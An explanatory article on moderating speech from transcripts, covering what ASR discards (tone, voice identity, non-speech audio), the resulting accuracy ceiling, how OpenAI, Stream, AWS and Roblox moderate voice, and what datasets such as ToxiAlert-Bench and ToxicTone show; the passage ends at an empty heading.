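# What transcript-based moderation of speech misses: tone, voice identity and non-speech audio

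## How does moderation by transcript work, and what does it discard?

Speech moderation means checking spoken audio against a set of rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Social platforms, games and live-streaming services apply it to what their users say to one another, and companies that run AI voice assistants apply it to both sides of the conversation. A common method, transcript-based moderation, reuses the tools that platforms already had for written posts. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the recorded speech into a transcript, and a second program decides from the text alone whether the speech breaks a rule. Developers sometimes have little choice but to use this method. For example, OpenAI's free moderation model accepts text and images but "doesn't classify audio", so developers must transcribe speech before using the model on it.

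### From microphone to verdict

A player might send a three-second voice message in a game's chat saying, "You're dead when I see you tomorrow." The phone or headset turns the sound into a waveform, a series of numbers that track air pressure, commonly 16,000 per second for speech recognition. The waveform still holds nearly everything a listener would use to interpret the message, including the speaker's pitch, any laugh at the end, and the sound of a television in the next room.

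Voice activity detection then finds the stretches that contain speech. Together AI, which sells transcription, documents a version in which a model computes a speech probability for each short frame of audio. Frames above a set threshold count as speech, and the software groups them into segments according to the silences between them. An example configuration from OpenAI sets the threshold at 0.5, adds 300 milliseconds of padding before the speech and ends the segment after 500 milliseconds of silence. A bang or a long instrumental passage can score below the threshold and be dropped at this step.

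ASR turns the surviving segment into a string of seven words. The text classifier then scores the string for each category of harm, perhaps 0.85 for violent threats and 0.02 for sexual content. If the operator has set the threshold for threats at 0.8, the score triggers an action, such as hiding the message or sending it to a human moderator. *Forgive or forget* (2026), a paper on systems that retrieve sound clips from written descriptions, contains about the simplest working version of this chain. A speech-to-text model called Silero writes the transcript, a text classifier called Detoxify scores it for toxicity, and the system removes any flagged file from the top results.

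Stream's *Audio Moderation*, documentation from a company that sells chat software to app developers, describes the same steps for a commercial service. Stream accepts the upload at once, transcribes it in the background, checks the transcript against the categories its customer has chosen, and blocks or flags the message some seconds or minutes later. Flagged clips go into a review queue with the transcript and a link to the audio. A moderator who listens can hear that the speaker was laughing and undo the flag. But moderators have no reason to play a clip that the text classifier passed unless another user reports it, so human review corrects wrong flags much more readily than missed harm.

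### Where the check sits

In the game example, the check applies to speech between people, and a delay of a few seconds matters little for a voice message that the recipient may not open for an hour. Delay matters more in live conversation with a voice assistant. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative, puts the delay from running a small transcription model and then a text classifier at 250 to 320 milliseconds per turn, which users notice.

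A check on what a user says to a voice assistant has to finish before the assistant starts to answer. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*, the manual for software that sits between an application and a model provider, describes one way to do this. The provider detects the end of the user's turn and transcribes it, and LiteLLM runs a text filter over the transcript before it lets the model respond. LiteLLM also has to switch off the model's automatic replies, because otherwise the model can start answering before the transcript arrives. If the filter finds a banned phrase, the assistant speaks a warning instead of a reply.

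In this arrangement, the model answers from the user's audio, while the filter works from a separate program's transcript. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, advises treating that transcript as "a rough guide to what the user said". In the older, chained design, one program transcribes the speech, a text model composes the answer and a third program speaks it. The filter and the model then work from the same text, and neither has access to the user's tone. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends this design where an application needs approvals and lasting records.

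The check can also run on the assistant's output. In OpenAI's developer kit, the safety rules run on the transcript of the reply, by default every 100 characters and once more at the end. Generating text usually takes less time than speaking it, so the software can often cut off a bad sentence before the user hears it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's consumer product can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

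### What drops out on the way to text

The classifier loses the same things at each of these positions. Researchers use "paralinguistic cue" for anything in a voice that carries meaning apart from the words, such as emotion, sarcasm or hesitation. "Non-speech audio" is sound that does not come from a voice. The table splits these into seven layers. The prosody example comes from *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025). The next four come from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice assistants by keeping harmless words fixed and changing the voice or the scene around them. The last two are simple illustrations.

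| Layer | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody | The pitch, loudness, rhythm and stress with which someone speaks words | "You're leaving already" is a question only because the pitch rises |
| Emotional delivery | The feeling in a voice, such as anger, fear or mockery | Someone asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, calmly or in a rage |
| Voice identity | The properties that mark a voice as a particular person's, or as a child's or an adult's | A child, and not an adult, asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb |
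| Overlapping speakers | Two or more people talking at once | A harmless request in the foreground covers an unsafe instruction behind it |
| Nonverbal vocalization | A sound that a voice makes without words, such as a moan, scream, sob or laugh | Sexual moaning runs underneath an explanation of physics |
| Background sound | Non-speech audio from the surroundings | Gunshots behind a man who is reading out a street address |
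| Music | Melody and rhythm, with or without lyrics | The tune of an extremist anthem, played without its words |

Transcription loses some layers more completely than others. When people talk over each other, some of their words may still appear in the transcript, run together or not attributed to any speaker. A song's lyrics can come through without its melody. Stream warns in its documentation that music and ambient noise count only to the extent that transcription produces recognizable words from them. Punctuation also conveys a little prosody. Yadavalli and colleagues point out that people invented question marks, italics and emojis largely to express in writing what the voice would have conveyed.

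These losses are all by design. An ASR system that transcribes "You're dead when I see you tomorrow" without error is working as intended, even though the transcript omits the laugh. Recognition errors are a separate problem. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* gives the example of a spoken "transfer 1000" transcribed as "transfer 100", and Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, reports that "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante", which removed the system's only clue that a quiz question was about Canada. More accurate recognition fixes errors like these, but capturing the laugh requires redesigning the transcript to record laughter.

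### Same transcript, same verdict

Loss by design puts a ceiling on what any text classifier can do, however good it is. Write A for the recording, g for the speech recognizer and T = g(A) for the transcript. The classifier f takes only T, so its verdict is f(T), or f(g(A)). Now take two recordings, a₁ and a₂, that produce the same transcript:

if g(a₁) = g(a₂), then f(g(a₁)) = f(g(a₂)).

The verdicts must match, however different the recordings sound. This is true for any f, from a list of banned words to the most capable language model on the market.

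Suppose a hundred clips have the transcript "You're dead when I see you tomorrow", and ninety of the speakers are teasing a friend while ten mean it. Because the transcripts are identical, the classifier gives every clip the same score, so any threshold flags either all of them or none. If it flags them all, its recall (the share of harmful clips that it flags) is 100%, but its precision (the share of flagged clips that are harmful) is only 10%, and ninety people lose a message over a joke. If it flags none, recall is zero and ten threats reach their targets. Flagging half of the clips at random would catch about five threats along with forty-five jokes, so precision would still be 10%.

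Moderation can fail by letting through speech that breaks a rule (under-enforcement) or by blocking speech that doesn't (over-enforcement). *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely by TikTok staff about moderating video and live streams, traces both failures to the transcript. Evidence in the sound can be lost before the classifier runs, and risky words can remain without the sights and sounds that made them innocent. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sorts toxic speech by whether the harm lies in the words, the delivery or both. Harm that lies only in the delivery is the hardest to catch from a transcript, because the text gives the classifier no reason to flag it.

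Billa puts a quantity on the loss. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. With Y as the correct label (threat or joke, say), the "acoustic surplus" of a task is

ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y),

that is, what the recording reveals about the label minus what the transcript reveals. It cannot fall below zero, because the recognizer computes the transcript from the recording and can add nothing about the speaker that was not already there. In the hundred clips, a ten-in-a-hundred chance of a threat amounts to about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The transcript is the same every time and removes none of it. If tone gave the speaker away every time, the audio would remove all of it, and the surplus would be 0.47 bits. Real voices are less obliging (some people joke deadpan, and some threaten quietly), so the true figure would be lower.

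Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the surplus is close to zero and the transcript is as good as the recording. Sorting news stories by topic is text-sufficient, and so, presumably, is enforcing a ban on a certain slur in any tone of voice, provided that the recognizer gets the word right. Detecting sarcasm or emotion is text-insufficient. Yadavalli and colleagues estimate that, for single sentences without wider context, audio carries roughly ten times as much information about either as the text does. The ceiling therefore matters little when a platform's rules ban certain words, but it may matter a great deal when they ban intimidation.

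Systems can also get around this ceiling without using audio. Many give the classifier earlier messages or the account's history along with the transcript. The text-based system that Ye and colleagues use for comparison, for example, adds contextual metadata. Such a system can treat two clips with the same words differently if their contexts differ. Knowing whether two players have been friends for years or met ten minutes ago may well clarify the meaning of "you're dead" more reliably than tone would. Context does not help with a stranger's first message or with non-speech sounds such as moans.

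### Measuring the errors

Engineers judge speech recognition by word error rate (WER). They count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

A recognizer could transcribe "You're dead when I see you tomorrow" as "You're dad when I see you tomorrow" or as "You're dead when I see ya tomorrow". Either transcript has one of seven words wrong, a word error rate (WER) of 14%, but only the second preserves the threat. Ye and colleagues make the general criticism that WER weights errors without regard to their consequences for policy.

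WER can also exceed 100%, since nothing limits the number of inserted words. In an extreme case, *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), a study of sarcasm detection, filtered recordings to remove the words but keep the melody of the speech, then ran ASR on them to check that the words were gone. The character error rate, which is calculated like WER but on characters, rose from 9% to 91% in English and from 14% to 154% in Chinese.

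An operator who lowers the threshold for flagging speech raises recall by catching more harm, but usually lowers precision by flagging more innocent speech. PR-AUC summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of harmful items in the test set. Ye and colleagues tested on one set with 12% violations and another with 8%, so random guessing would score about 0.12 and 0.08, and a score of 0.5 would be far above chance on either. Plain accuracy would mislead here, because a program that never flagged anything would be about 92% accurate on the second set.

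Two technologies can distinguish recordings that have the same transcript, because they take the recording as input. Sound-event detection classifies sounds such as screams, shots or music directly from the audio and can run beside a transcript. An audio language model accepts encoded sound, with or without a transcript. In the one Ye and colleagues built, an encoder turns stretches of waveform into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with any text. A model that receives the sound can still miss cues in it. The encoder may not retain a cue such as a sneer, the connecting network may not pass it on, or the language model may not use it. Billa compared an audio language model called Ultravox with a system that transcribed the speech and passed the text to the same underlying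 language model. On news classification, the two gave nearly identical answers, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time.

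## Which products moderate speech by transcript, and why?

Stream moderates voice messages only by transcript, and OpenAI used transcripts for most of the content checks on the voice assistant it launched in 2024. Other operators have moved partly away from transcripts. Amazon sells a service that it says uses tone and pitch as well as words. Roblox, an online gaming platform, classifies its voice chat directly from the audio, but it trained the classifier largely on labels that came from transcripts. It is unclear from public documents how much the checks on OpenAI's current assistant rely on text and how much on audio.

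### OpenAI's voice assistants

GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's 2024 voice assistant, processed and produced sound without converting it to text, but its moderation still depended on text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, the company ran its existing moderation classifier over transcripts of the user's speech and the model's replies, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. A stricter rule on erotic and violent requests also used transcripts. OpenAI added a separate classifier for the assistant's voice and filters for music.

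OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety training in much the same way. It converted written test prompts to speech with a synthetic voice, fed the speech to the model and scored the text of the reply. It judged the audio itself only when necessary, as in tests for voice cloning. The model scored 0.93 for avoiding unsafe answers to spoken prompts, against 0.95 for written ones, and its rate of needless refusals barely changed.

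Those scores are good evidence that GPT-4o's refusals carried over from typed to spoken prompts, but much weaker evidence about the effect of delivery, since a synthetic voice reading out a prompt doesn't sound like someone shouting it in a crowded room. OpenAI concedes that intonation, background noise and people talking over each other could change the model's behavior, and that scoring the text misses sound effects and background noise in the model's own output. Its testers saw anecdotal signs that the safeguards weakened when the input was noisy, echoing or of low quality, or when someone interrupted the model.

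In July 2026 OpenAI replaced this assistant with GPT-Live, which is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI says it designed the safeguards to match those for its text models, with some additions for voice. The system checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation, and it can interrupt or end the call or show support resources as text. OpenAI also applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to voice as to text. Unlike the GPT-4o card, the GPT-Live card doesn't specify whether the live checks use a transcript, the audio or both, so readers can't tell whether a menacing tone could trigger an intervention if the words were harmless.

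*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an engineering post from the following month, suggests a possible reason. Text-based checks normally work on turns (the user's message, then the assistant's), but full-duplex speech has no clean turns. The post explains how OpenAI's server reconstructs them. As audio arrives, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message stays provisional, so its wording and even its speaker can change. The server makes the message final once someone has held the floor for long enough. A quick "mm hmm" from the assistant may never become a message.

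These messages support ChatGPT's on-screen conversation and "parts of our analytics and safety infrastructure", so at least some of OpenAI's safety checks work on units that software assembles with the help of a transcript. Those checks may use more than the words, because a classifier could also receive the matching stretch of audio. Uberti and Malkani don't specify whether the checks use provisional or final messages. A check on provisional text might react to "I could kill" before the speaker reaches "for a coffee", while a check on final text would avoid that mistake but might run after the assistant has started answering.

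GPT-Live can also hand harder questions to one of OpenAI's text models while it keeps talking. The text model's safety training then shapes the answer, and its other safeguards also apply in high-risk fields such as biology. This adds a second layer of protection against spoken requests for dangerous technical help, where the danger is mainly in the words, but it helps little with requests that are dangerous because of how someone says them.

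The tests for GPT-Live are closer to real use than those for GPT-4o, but they still provide little evidence about tone. One set starts from recordings that users agreed to share. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response, but this doesn't make clear whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. The other set consists of difficult prompts that OpenAI writes from its safety policies and converts to synthetic speech. On the recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for handling requests about illicit behavior, up from 0.74 for its predecessor, and 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI calls statistically insignificant.

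Some of the improvement probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test cases. It picked ones that the older model handled badly, so almost any replacement that failed on different cases would score better. The scores also measure only the model's replies, not the live checks around it, and OpenAI gives neither recall nor a false-alarm rate for those checks. Human testers tried child-like voices, impersonation and distorted audio, but with the live checks switched off. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no numbers. The July card covers the launch version, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index now lists another card for GPT-Live-1.1.

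Developers who build on OpenAI's voice models face a similar uncertainty. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says the company runs "active classifiers" over live sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its rules, but again doesn't specify what input the classifiers use.

### Services that other companies buy

Stream is much more explicit about its method, stating in its documentation that "only spoken content is analyzed". Some speech also escapes moderation for reasons unrelated to tone. Stream doesn't moderate files that are larger than 25 MB or in unsupported formats. A customer's existing text rules don't automatically apply to transcripts. Audio moderation also stays off until the customer sets a rule for it, so a platform could miss far more harmful speech because of a setting like this than because of sarcasm.

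AssemblyAI, a transcription company, offers moderation as an option within a transcription request. AssemblyAI's *Content Moderation* shows that the customer gets back passages of the transcript, each with a topic label, a confidence score and a severity score. In the sample, a radio interview about wildfire smoke, the software labels one passage "disasters" with 81% confidence and others "health issues". AssemblyAI doesn't state whether the model uses anything besides the text. That may hardly matter for sorting programs by topic, but labels like these would be a poor guide to whether one player is bullying another.

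By contrast, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in *Detecting toxic speech* that its toxicity detection service uses "speech cues, such as tones and pitch" along with the text to find toxic intent. The service divides a recording at natural pauses and scores each segment from 0 to 1 in seven categories, including threats, insults and sexual speech. AWS presents this as an improvement on systems that search for particular terms, but its documentation gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with a text-only version to show whether tone helps.

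The AWS categories still depend heavily on language. For example, profanity is speech containing offensive words or phrases, and sexual speech refers directly or indirectly to bodies or sex. Tone could help decide whether an insult was serious, but a wordless moan doesn't obviously fit any of the definitions. The service also handles only US English, and it only accepts recordings in batches, so it can't stop abuse in a live conversation.

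### Voice chat on Roblox

Roblox moderates live voice conversation, which Roblox (2025) put at 1.1 million hours a day in 28 languages. Its classifier takes up to 15 seconds of audio and returns a score for each type of violation, without producing a transcript. A second model sets the consequence, which starts with a warning and becomes more severe if the behavior continues. Because the classifier receives the sound, it can in principle use volume and tone, which Roblox considers relevant to whether speech breaks its rules.

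Roblox's voice moderation model learned mostly from labels based on transcripts. *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that Roblox had almost no human-labeled voice recordings, and that labeling thousands of hours in each language would have taken years. So Roblox transcribed recordings with publicly available ASR software, ran the text through its existing filter for typed chat, and used the result to label the audio. If a player said "nice job" with obvious contempt, the filter would presumably pass the words, and the recording would enter the training set labeled as harmless. Training on enough such examples teaches a model to ignore the contempt.

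Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that labels from transcripts "can't fully capture the nuances" of voice chat, and describes a second stage of training on recordings labeled by people. The updated model's recall on English rose from 30.9% to 59.1% at the same rate of false alarms. The human labels may have contributed to that, but Roblox also changed the model's design and used far more data, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown. For the third version, Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports 250,000 hours of machine-labeled speech and 29,000 hours labeled by people. If the machine labels still came from transcripts, then transcripts supplied about nine-tenths of the labeled hours.

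The third version catches 61% of violations, averaged over the languages that Roblox users speak, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless clips. Recall varies widely by language, with Roblox reporting 75.2% in Polish, 67.9% in English and 29.5% in Czech on the model's download page. The model also has a category for "disruptive audio", the one most likely to involve sounds without words, but Roblox left it out of the evaluation. All these figures come from Roblox's own tests on its own data.

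Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many wrong flags, because most speech is harmless. The English precision of 68.5% implies that about 3% of the test clips contained violations. If the share in ordinary conversation were 0.5%, with the same recall and false alarm rate, only about 25% of flags would be correct. Roblox warned that its first model, which scored a PR-AUC above 0.95 on a test set rich in violations, was more likely to produce false positives across all voice chat, and began with cautious thresholds.

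Roblox staff have also given one of the better arguments for looking mainly at words. PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines* reports a 2025 conference talk by Kiran Bhat, a senior technical director at Roblox, and Hannes Heikinheimo, its head of voice safety. Bhat said four categories cover at least 85% of what counts as toxic, and a list of the top fifty keywords captures the "vast majority" of offenses. This is plausible for a platform that bans profanity, because saying a banned word is itself an offense there.

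It's less clear how far the figure applies to other abuse. PC Gamer doesn't explain how Roblox counted the offenses. If Roblox found them with software trained on the output of a text filter, the count would overrepresent offenses with recognizable words, and a keyword list would cover most of them. Abuse that depended on delivery would be missing from both the total and the list. Bhat said in the same talk that moderators need "the tone and the intensity" of speech to judge whether it is toxic. Heikinheimo added that people still do better than software on rare and borderline cases.

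### The case for transcripts

The most practical reason to use transcripts is that tools for moderating text already exist. OpenAI could apply its existing classifier to GPT-4o as soon as it had a transcript, and it writes that converting old written tests to speech let it reuse datasets and tooling. Roblox used its written-chat filter to label data in weeks instead of years, though it then used the labels to build a system that doesn't depend on transcripts. Smaller companies have fewer alternatives. ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open-source safety tools, notes that most open safety models can't process audio and that teams running voice products have had to build that capability from scratch.

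Language coverage is another reason to moderate by transcript. Stream officially supports transcription in 57 languages, and customers can pair it with a language model that has no fixed language list. Roblox's audio classifier supports 30 languages after several years of work, with poor recall in some of them, and Amazon's service supports one. But support for a language doesn't guarantee good moderation in it. Stream's documentation gives no recall figures for any of its 57 languages, so there is no way to tell whether it moderates Czech better than Roblox does.

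Roblox found it faster and less resource-intensive to moderate audio directly, although cost and speed are often given as reasons for preferring text. Roblox writes that transcribing all of its voice chat would have been "prohibitively slow and resource intensive". Its compact audio model needed 50 milliseconds to process each second of speech and was, by the company's account, equally accurate. The difference is largely due to scale. OpenAI charges $0.017 a minute for live transcription. At that price, an app with 1,000 minutes of voice messages a day would pay $17 a day, too little to justify training its own audio classifier. Roblox's 1.1 million hours a day would cost about $1.1 million. Roblox could run free software on its own machines for much less, but it would still have a strong incentive to skip transcription.

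Some products need a transcript for reasons other than moderation. ChatGPT, for example, displays a written version of a voice conversation, so running a text classifier over it adds comparatively little work. This may be why products still use transcripts with models that can hold a conversation without them.

Transcripts also make moderation decisions easier to review and contest. A moderator can read a flagged message faster than they can listen to it, and a user who appeals can see which sentence broke the rule. An audio classifier's harassment score of 0.91 doesn't explain what the user did wrong. Roblox ran into this problem and began exploring models that identify key words along with the violation, partly to give users context when it punishes them. A fair appeal may still require someone to listen to the recording.

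Moderation rules also change, and text systems can be easier to update. Roblox says that when it revises its voice policy, older training labels become obsolete, and it had to add a separate output to its model to keep learning from data labeled under the old rules. An operator that checks transcripts with a general language model can often rewrite the model's instructions instead. The operator can also easily run old transcripts through the new rules to see what would have been blocked.

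Finally, a text classifier doesn't receive the speaker's accent, so it can't judge them by it. Voices can reveal identity, nationality and other personal traits, and OpenAI treated using them to identify people as a privacy and surveillance risk in GPT-4o. Sending the classifier only text limits what it can infer about the speaker and what information could be misused. The privacy gain is smaller if the operator keeps the recording, which it must do for a while if moderators need to check the transcript against what the person said.

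## How much harmful speech is missed when only the words are read?

There appears to be no published estimate of how much harmful speech in ordinary conversation is harmful only because of its delivery. The closest evidence comes from TikTok, where switching from transcripts to audio clearly improved the detection of sexual content but made little difference for violence. In the research dataset ToxiAlert-Bench, even a perfect text classifier would miss 41% of the harmful clips, but the researchers made almost all of those with synthetic voices. Among the dataset's real recordings, the share is about 3%.

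### TikTok's test on platform traffic

Ye and colleagues compared transcripts with audio for videos and live streams from three months of traffic, in more than 100 languages. They judged about 45,500 items under a sexual content policy, which 12% violated, and 117,403 under a violence policy, which 8% violated. At least three people labeled each item, and up to six labeled the ambiguous ones. A violation counted as high-confidence only if its label led the next most popular one by at least two votes.

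The transcript version of the system received ASR text and contextual metadata. Two audio versions received the same metadata, with the sound instead of the transcript. In one, Ye and colleagues froze the underlying language model, so training couldn't change how it processed the audio components' output. In the other, they trained the whole model.

| Version | Sexual content: PR-AUC (95% interval) | Violence: PR-AUC (95% interval) |
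|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402 to 0.495) | 0.559 (0.520 to 0.599) |
| Audio, language model frozen | 0.488 (0.442 to 0.534) | 0.562 (0.525 to 0.602) |
| Audio, whole model trained | 0.554 (0.509 to 0.599) | 0.580 (0.542 to 0.619) |

For sexual content, the fully trained audio version beat the transcript version by 0.107, and their intervals don't overlap. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 55% of the audio version's flags were correct, against 45% for the transcript version. For violence, the gain was only 0.021, and the intervals mostly overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, because all the versions ran on the same items and a hard batch would lower every score together. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an interval for the difference between two versions would be more informative, but they don't report one.

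They attribute the larger gain on sexual content to violations that depend on tone or non-speech sounds. This is plausible, since a transcript leaves out moaning. But they didn't sort the items by type of cue, so they can't show that these violations produced the gain.

Most of the improvement came when the full model was trained. Replacing the transcript with audio while the language model stayed frozen added 0.041 for sexual content and 0.003 for violence, and training the rest of the model added another 0.066 and 0.018. That training may have been necessary for the model to use the sound, or it may have taught the model TikTok's policies better, which could have helped a transcript version too. Ye and colleagues report only one transcript version and don't specify whether they trained it as thoroughly, so part of the gap between the audio and transcript versions could come from unequal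 training.

Ye and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of lost sound from the effects of transcription errors and policy training. If the recognizer garbles a threat in Thai and the audio model catches it, the result counts in favor of audio just as a detected scream would. The paper doesn't break down the results by language, which would help because a gain concentrated in languages with poor speech recognition would point to transcription errors. Better transcription might not close the gap on its own, though, since a version of the model that transcribed more accurately was worse at moderation.

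Readers also can't tell from the results how many violations each version missed, because PR-AUC covers every possible threshold and Ye and colleagues don't give recall at the one TikTok uses. They don't mention video frames in this comparison either. If the labelers judged the whole video, some violations would have been visible only on screen, and no version could have found them reliably from sound or text. Outside researchers can't check any of this because the data and policies are private.

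### A dataset that labels words and delivery separately

Each clip in ToxiAlert-Bench has a label for where the harm lies, which TikTok's comparison lacks. Ba and colleagues assembled the 32,561 English clips, about 61 hours, from real and synthetic speech.

The 19,745 real clips come from eight existing collections, which include audiobooks, celebrity interviews, acted dialogue and episodes of the sitcom *Friends*. Two AI models that accept audio screened 296,717 recordings for harmful content, noting its type and whether it lay in the words or the tone. People lightly checked the labels when the models agreed, and an annotator relabeled the clip when the models disagreed. This process found 9,921 toxic clips. Ba and colleagues kept the 9,824 that fitted their categories and added a similar number of safe clips.

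For the 12,816 synthetic clips, GPT-4o wrote emotionally charged sentences with harmless wording, such as one about finding an old diary in an attic. The speech generator DubbingX read them in character voices that the researchers expected to sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual. Half of the synthetic clips are toxic and half are neutral, partly so that a classifier couldn't succeed by treating every synthetic voice as harmful. Two experts independently labeled the whole dataset, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

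In the dataset, 6,953 clips are labelled toxic only in their words, 6,728 only in their delivery, 2,551 in both, and 16,329 are labelled safe. "Toxic" is defined broadly. An audiobook passage that mentions slavery counts as racial discrimination, and the clips that are toxic only in delivery are all sarcastic, frightening or sexual. Few platforms would punish someone for reading a line about an old diary in a creepy voice. The dataset is therefore better suited to testing whether software responds to delivery than whether it enforces realistic rules.

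General-purpose audio models were very poor at identifying harmful delivery. Ba and colleagues asked three of them whether each clip was harmful and, if so, whether the harm came from the words, the delivery or both. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. For harmful delivery, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 19.6, Qwen2-Audio 3.8 and GPT-4o Audio 0.3. Their scores for harmful words were better but still poor, at 42.7, 34.8 and 27.3 respectively.

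GPT-4o Audio's 71.5% accuracy on delivery is about what it would get by always answering "no", because 71.5% of the clips have no harmful delivery. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

ToxiAlert, a classifier that Ba and colleagues trained on the dataset, scored 83.3 for harmful delivery and 75.7 for harmful words. Among clips where only the delivery was harmful, it correctly categorized 91.6% of the sarcastic ones, 97.6% of the frightening ones and 98.1% of the sexual ones. These figures probably overstate its ability because the training and test clips came from the same speech generator. ToxiAlert may have learned to recognize certain character voices instead of sarcasm or menace in general.

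ToxiAlert's lead shrank on DeToxy-B, an older English dataset from *DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021). ToxiAlert had an F1 of 55.8 there, and GPT-4o Audio had 54.3. ToxiAlert caught 81% of the toxic clips while GPT-4o Audio caught 49%, but the reported scores imply that ToxiAlert also flagged about 36% of the harmless clips, compared with 10% for GPT-4o Audio. A platform could hardly use a classifier with that many false alarms to block speech automatically.

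### The best a transcript could do

Ba and colleagues don't report results for any system that they identify as transcript-based, but their labels make it possible to calculate the best result such a system could achieve. Suppose that the transcripts are perfect, and that the text classifier flags every clip with harmful words and nothing else. It would catch the clips that are toxic in their words, with or without a toxic delivery:

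recall = (6,953 + 2,551) / 16,232 = 9,504 / 16,232 ≈ 58.6%.

The other 6,728 toxic clips have harmless wording, so the classifier could catch them only by risking false alarms.

A text classifier trained on this dataset might exceed 58.6% in practice. GPT-4o wrote the toxic synthetic sentences from prompts about horror, sarcasm and sexual tension, and the safe ones from neutral prompts. A classifier could learn that sentences about attics and old diaries tend to be spoken in a frightening voice. That would raise its score on this dataset but wouldn't help on a real platform, where people say menacing things in many different words.

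The limit depends heavily on the category and on whether the synthetic clips are included. The table's last column assumes that all 6,408 toxic synthetic clips are toxic only in their delivery, as Ba and colleagues intended.

| Category | Toxic clips | Highest possible recall, all clips | Highest possible recall, real clips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 2,824 | 16.6% | 68.9% |
| Horror | 2,867 | 14.6% | 83.6% |
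| Sexual content | 3,026 | 36.4% | 97.7% |
| The other four categories | 7,515 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 16,232 | 58.6% | 96.7% |

The 58.6% therefore mostly reflects how many synthetic clips Ba and colleagues decided to make, so it can't be used to estimate how often transcripts miss harm in real conversation. The limit would have been 42% if they had made twice as many toxic synthetic clips, and 96.7% if they had made none.

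The figure of about 3% from the real clips isn't a reliable estimate of how much harmful speech transcripts miss, either. Audiobooks and celebrity interviews contain little of the bullying found in game chat. The screening models may also have overlooked harm in the voice, which similar models rarely noticed in the later tests. The 100% for the other four categories, which include violence and discrimination, follows from how the clips were labeled. Ba and colleagues found that only sarcasm, horror and sexual content were consistently toxic through delivery alone, and no clip in any other category has the delivery-only label. All 208 clips labeled as threats, for instance, have harmful words, so the dataset has no examples of a polite sentence made threatening by how the speaker says it.

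### Datasets that start from the words

Other datasets contain more real speech, but text classifiers usually selected the recordings that people listened to. DeToxy-B has 20,271 utterances, 5,077 of them toxic. Ba and colleagues describe its labels as based only on text, but Ghosh and colleagues write that three annotators used both the transcript and the recording. Even so, the dataset can't be used to measure how much harm a transcript misses, because its labels don't record whether the harm was in the words or the voice. The dataset also includes only speech collections in which a text classifier flagged at least 10% of utterances.

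The results on DeToxy-B suggest that most of the harm in its speech is in the words. A text classifier using accurate transcripts reached an F1 of 0.934, compared with 0.877 for the best audio classifier. With transcripts from automatic speech recognition, the best text result fell to 0.744. This drop was due to transcription errors, since the recognizers of the time got between 27% and 43% of words wrong, so it is little evidence about the importance of tone.

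In *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone as the source of harm in Mandarin speech from the web. They first ran a text classifier over the transcripts of 770,000 clips and kept only the 52,000 or so that scored above 0.75 for toxicity. This removed about 93% of the clips before anyone listened to them, presumably including most of those that combined polite words with a hostile tone, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how common such clips are.

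It does show that the voice can help to interpret words that already look suspicious. Luo and colleagues' classifier caught 59% of the toxic clips with a precision of 56% when it used only features of the transcript. When they added features from a model trained to recognize emotion in speech, it caught 70% with the same precision. This is among the more direct measurements on real speech of what a transcript leaves out, though Luo and colleagues don't report confidence intervals.

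The benefit also varied with the source of the harm. When annotators blamed specific words, every version of the classifier did about equally well. Combining transcript, emotion and general speech features worked best for angry and sarcastic tones. The transcript alone worked best for threatening tones, although the dataset has only about 560 examples.

ToxicTone also provides some evidence of over-enforcement. The text classifier had flagged nearly all of the 52,062 clips, but annotators who listened to them judged only 16,727, about 32%, to be toxic. A platform that acted on those flags would have been wrong about two times in three. A friendly tone may have made some rude words harmless, but transcription errors or a poor text classifier may also explain some of the false flags. Luo and colleagues don't estimate how much each contributed.

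### Evidence that the words matter most

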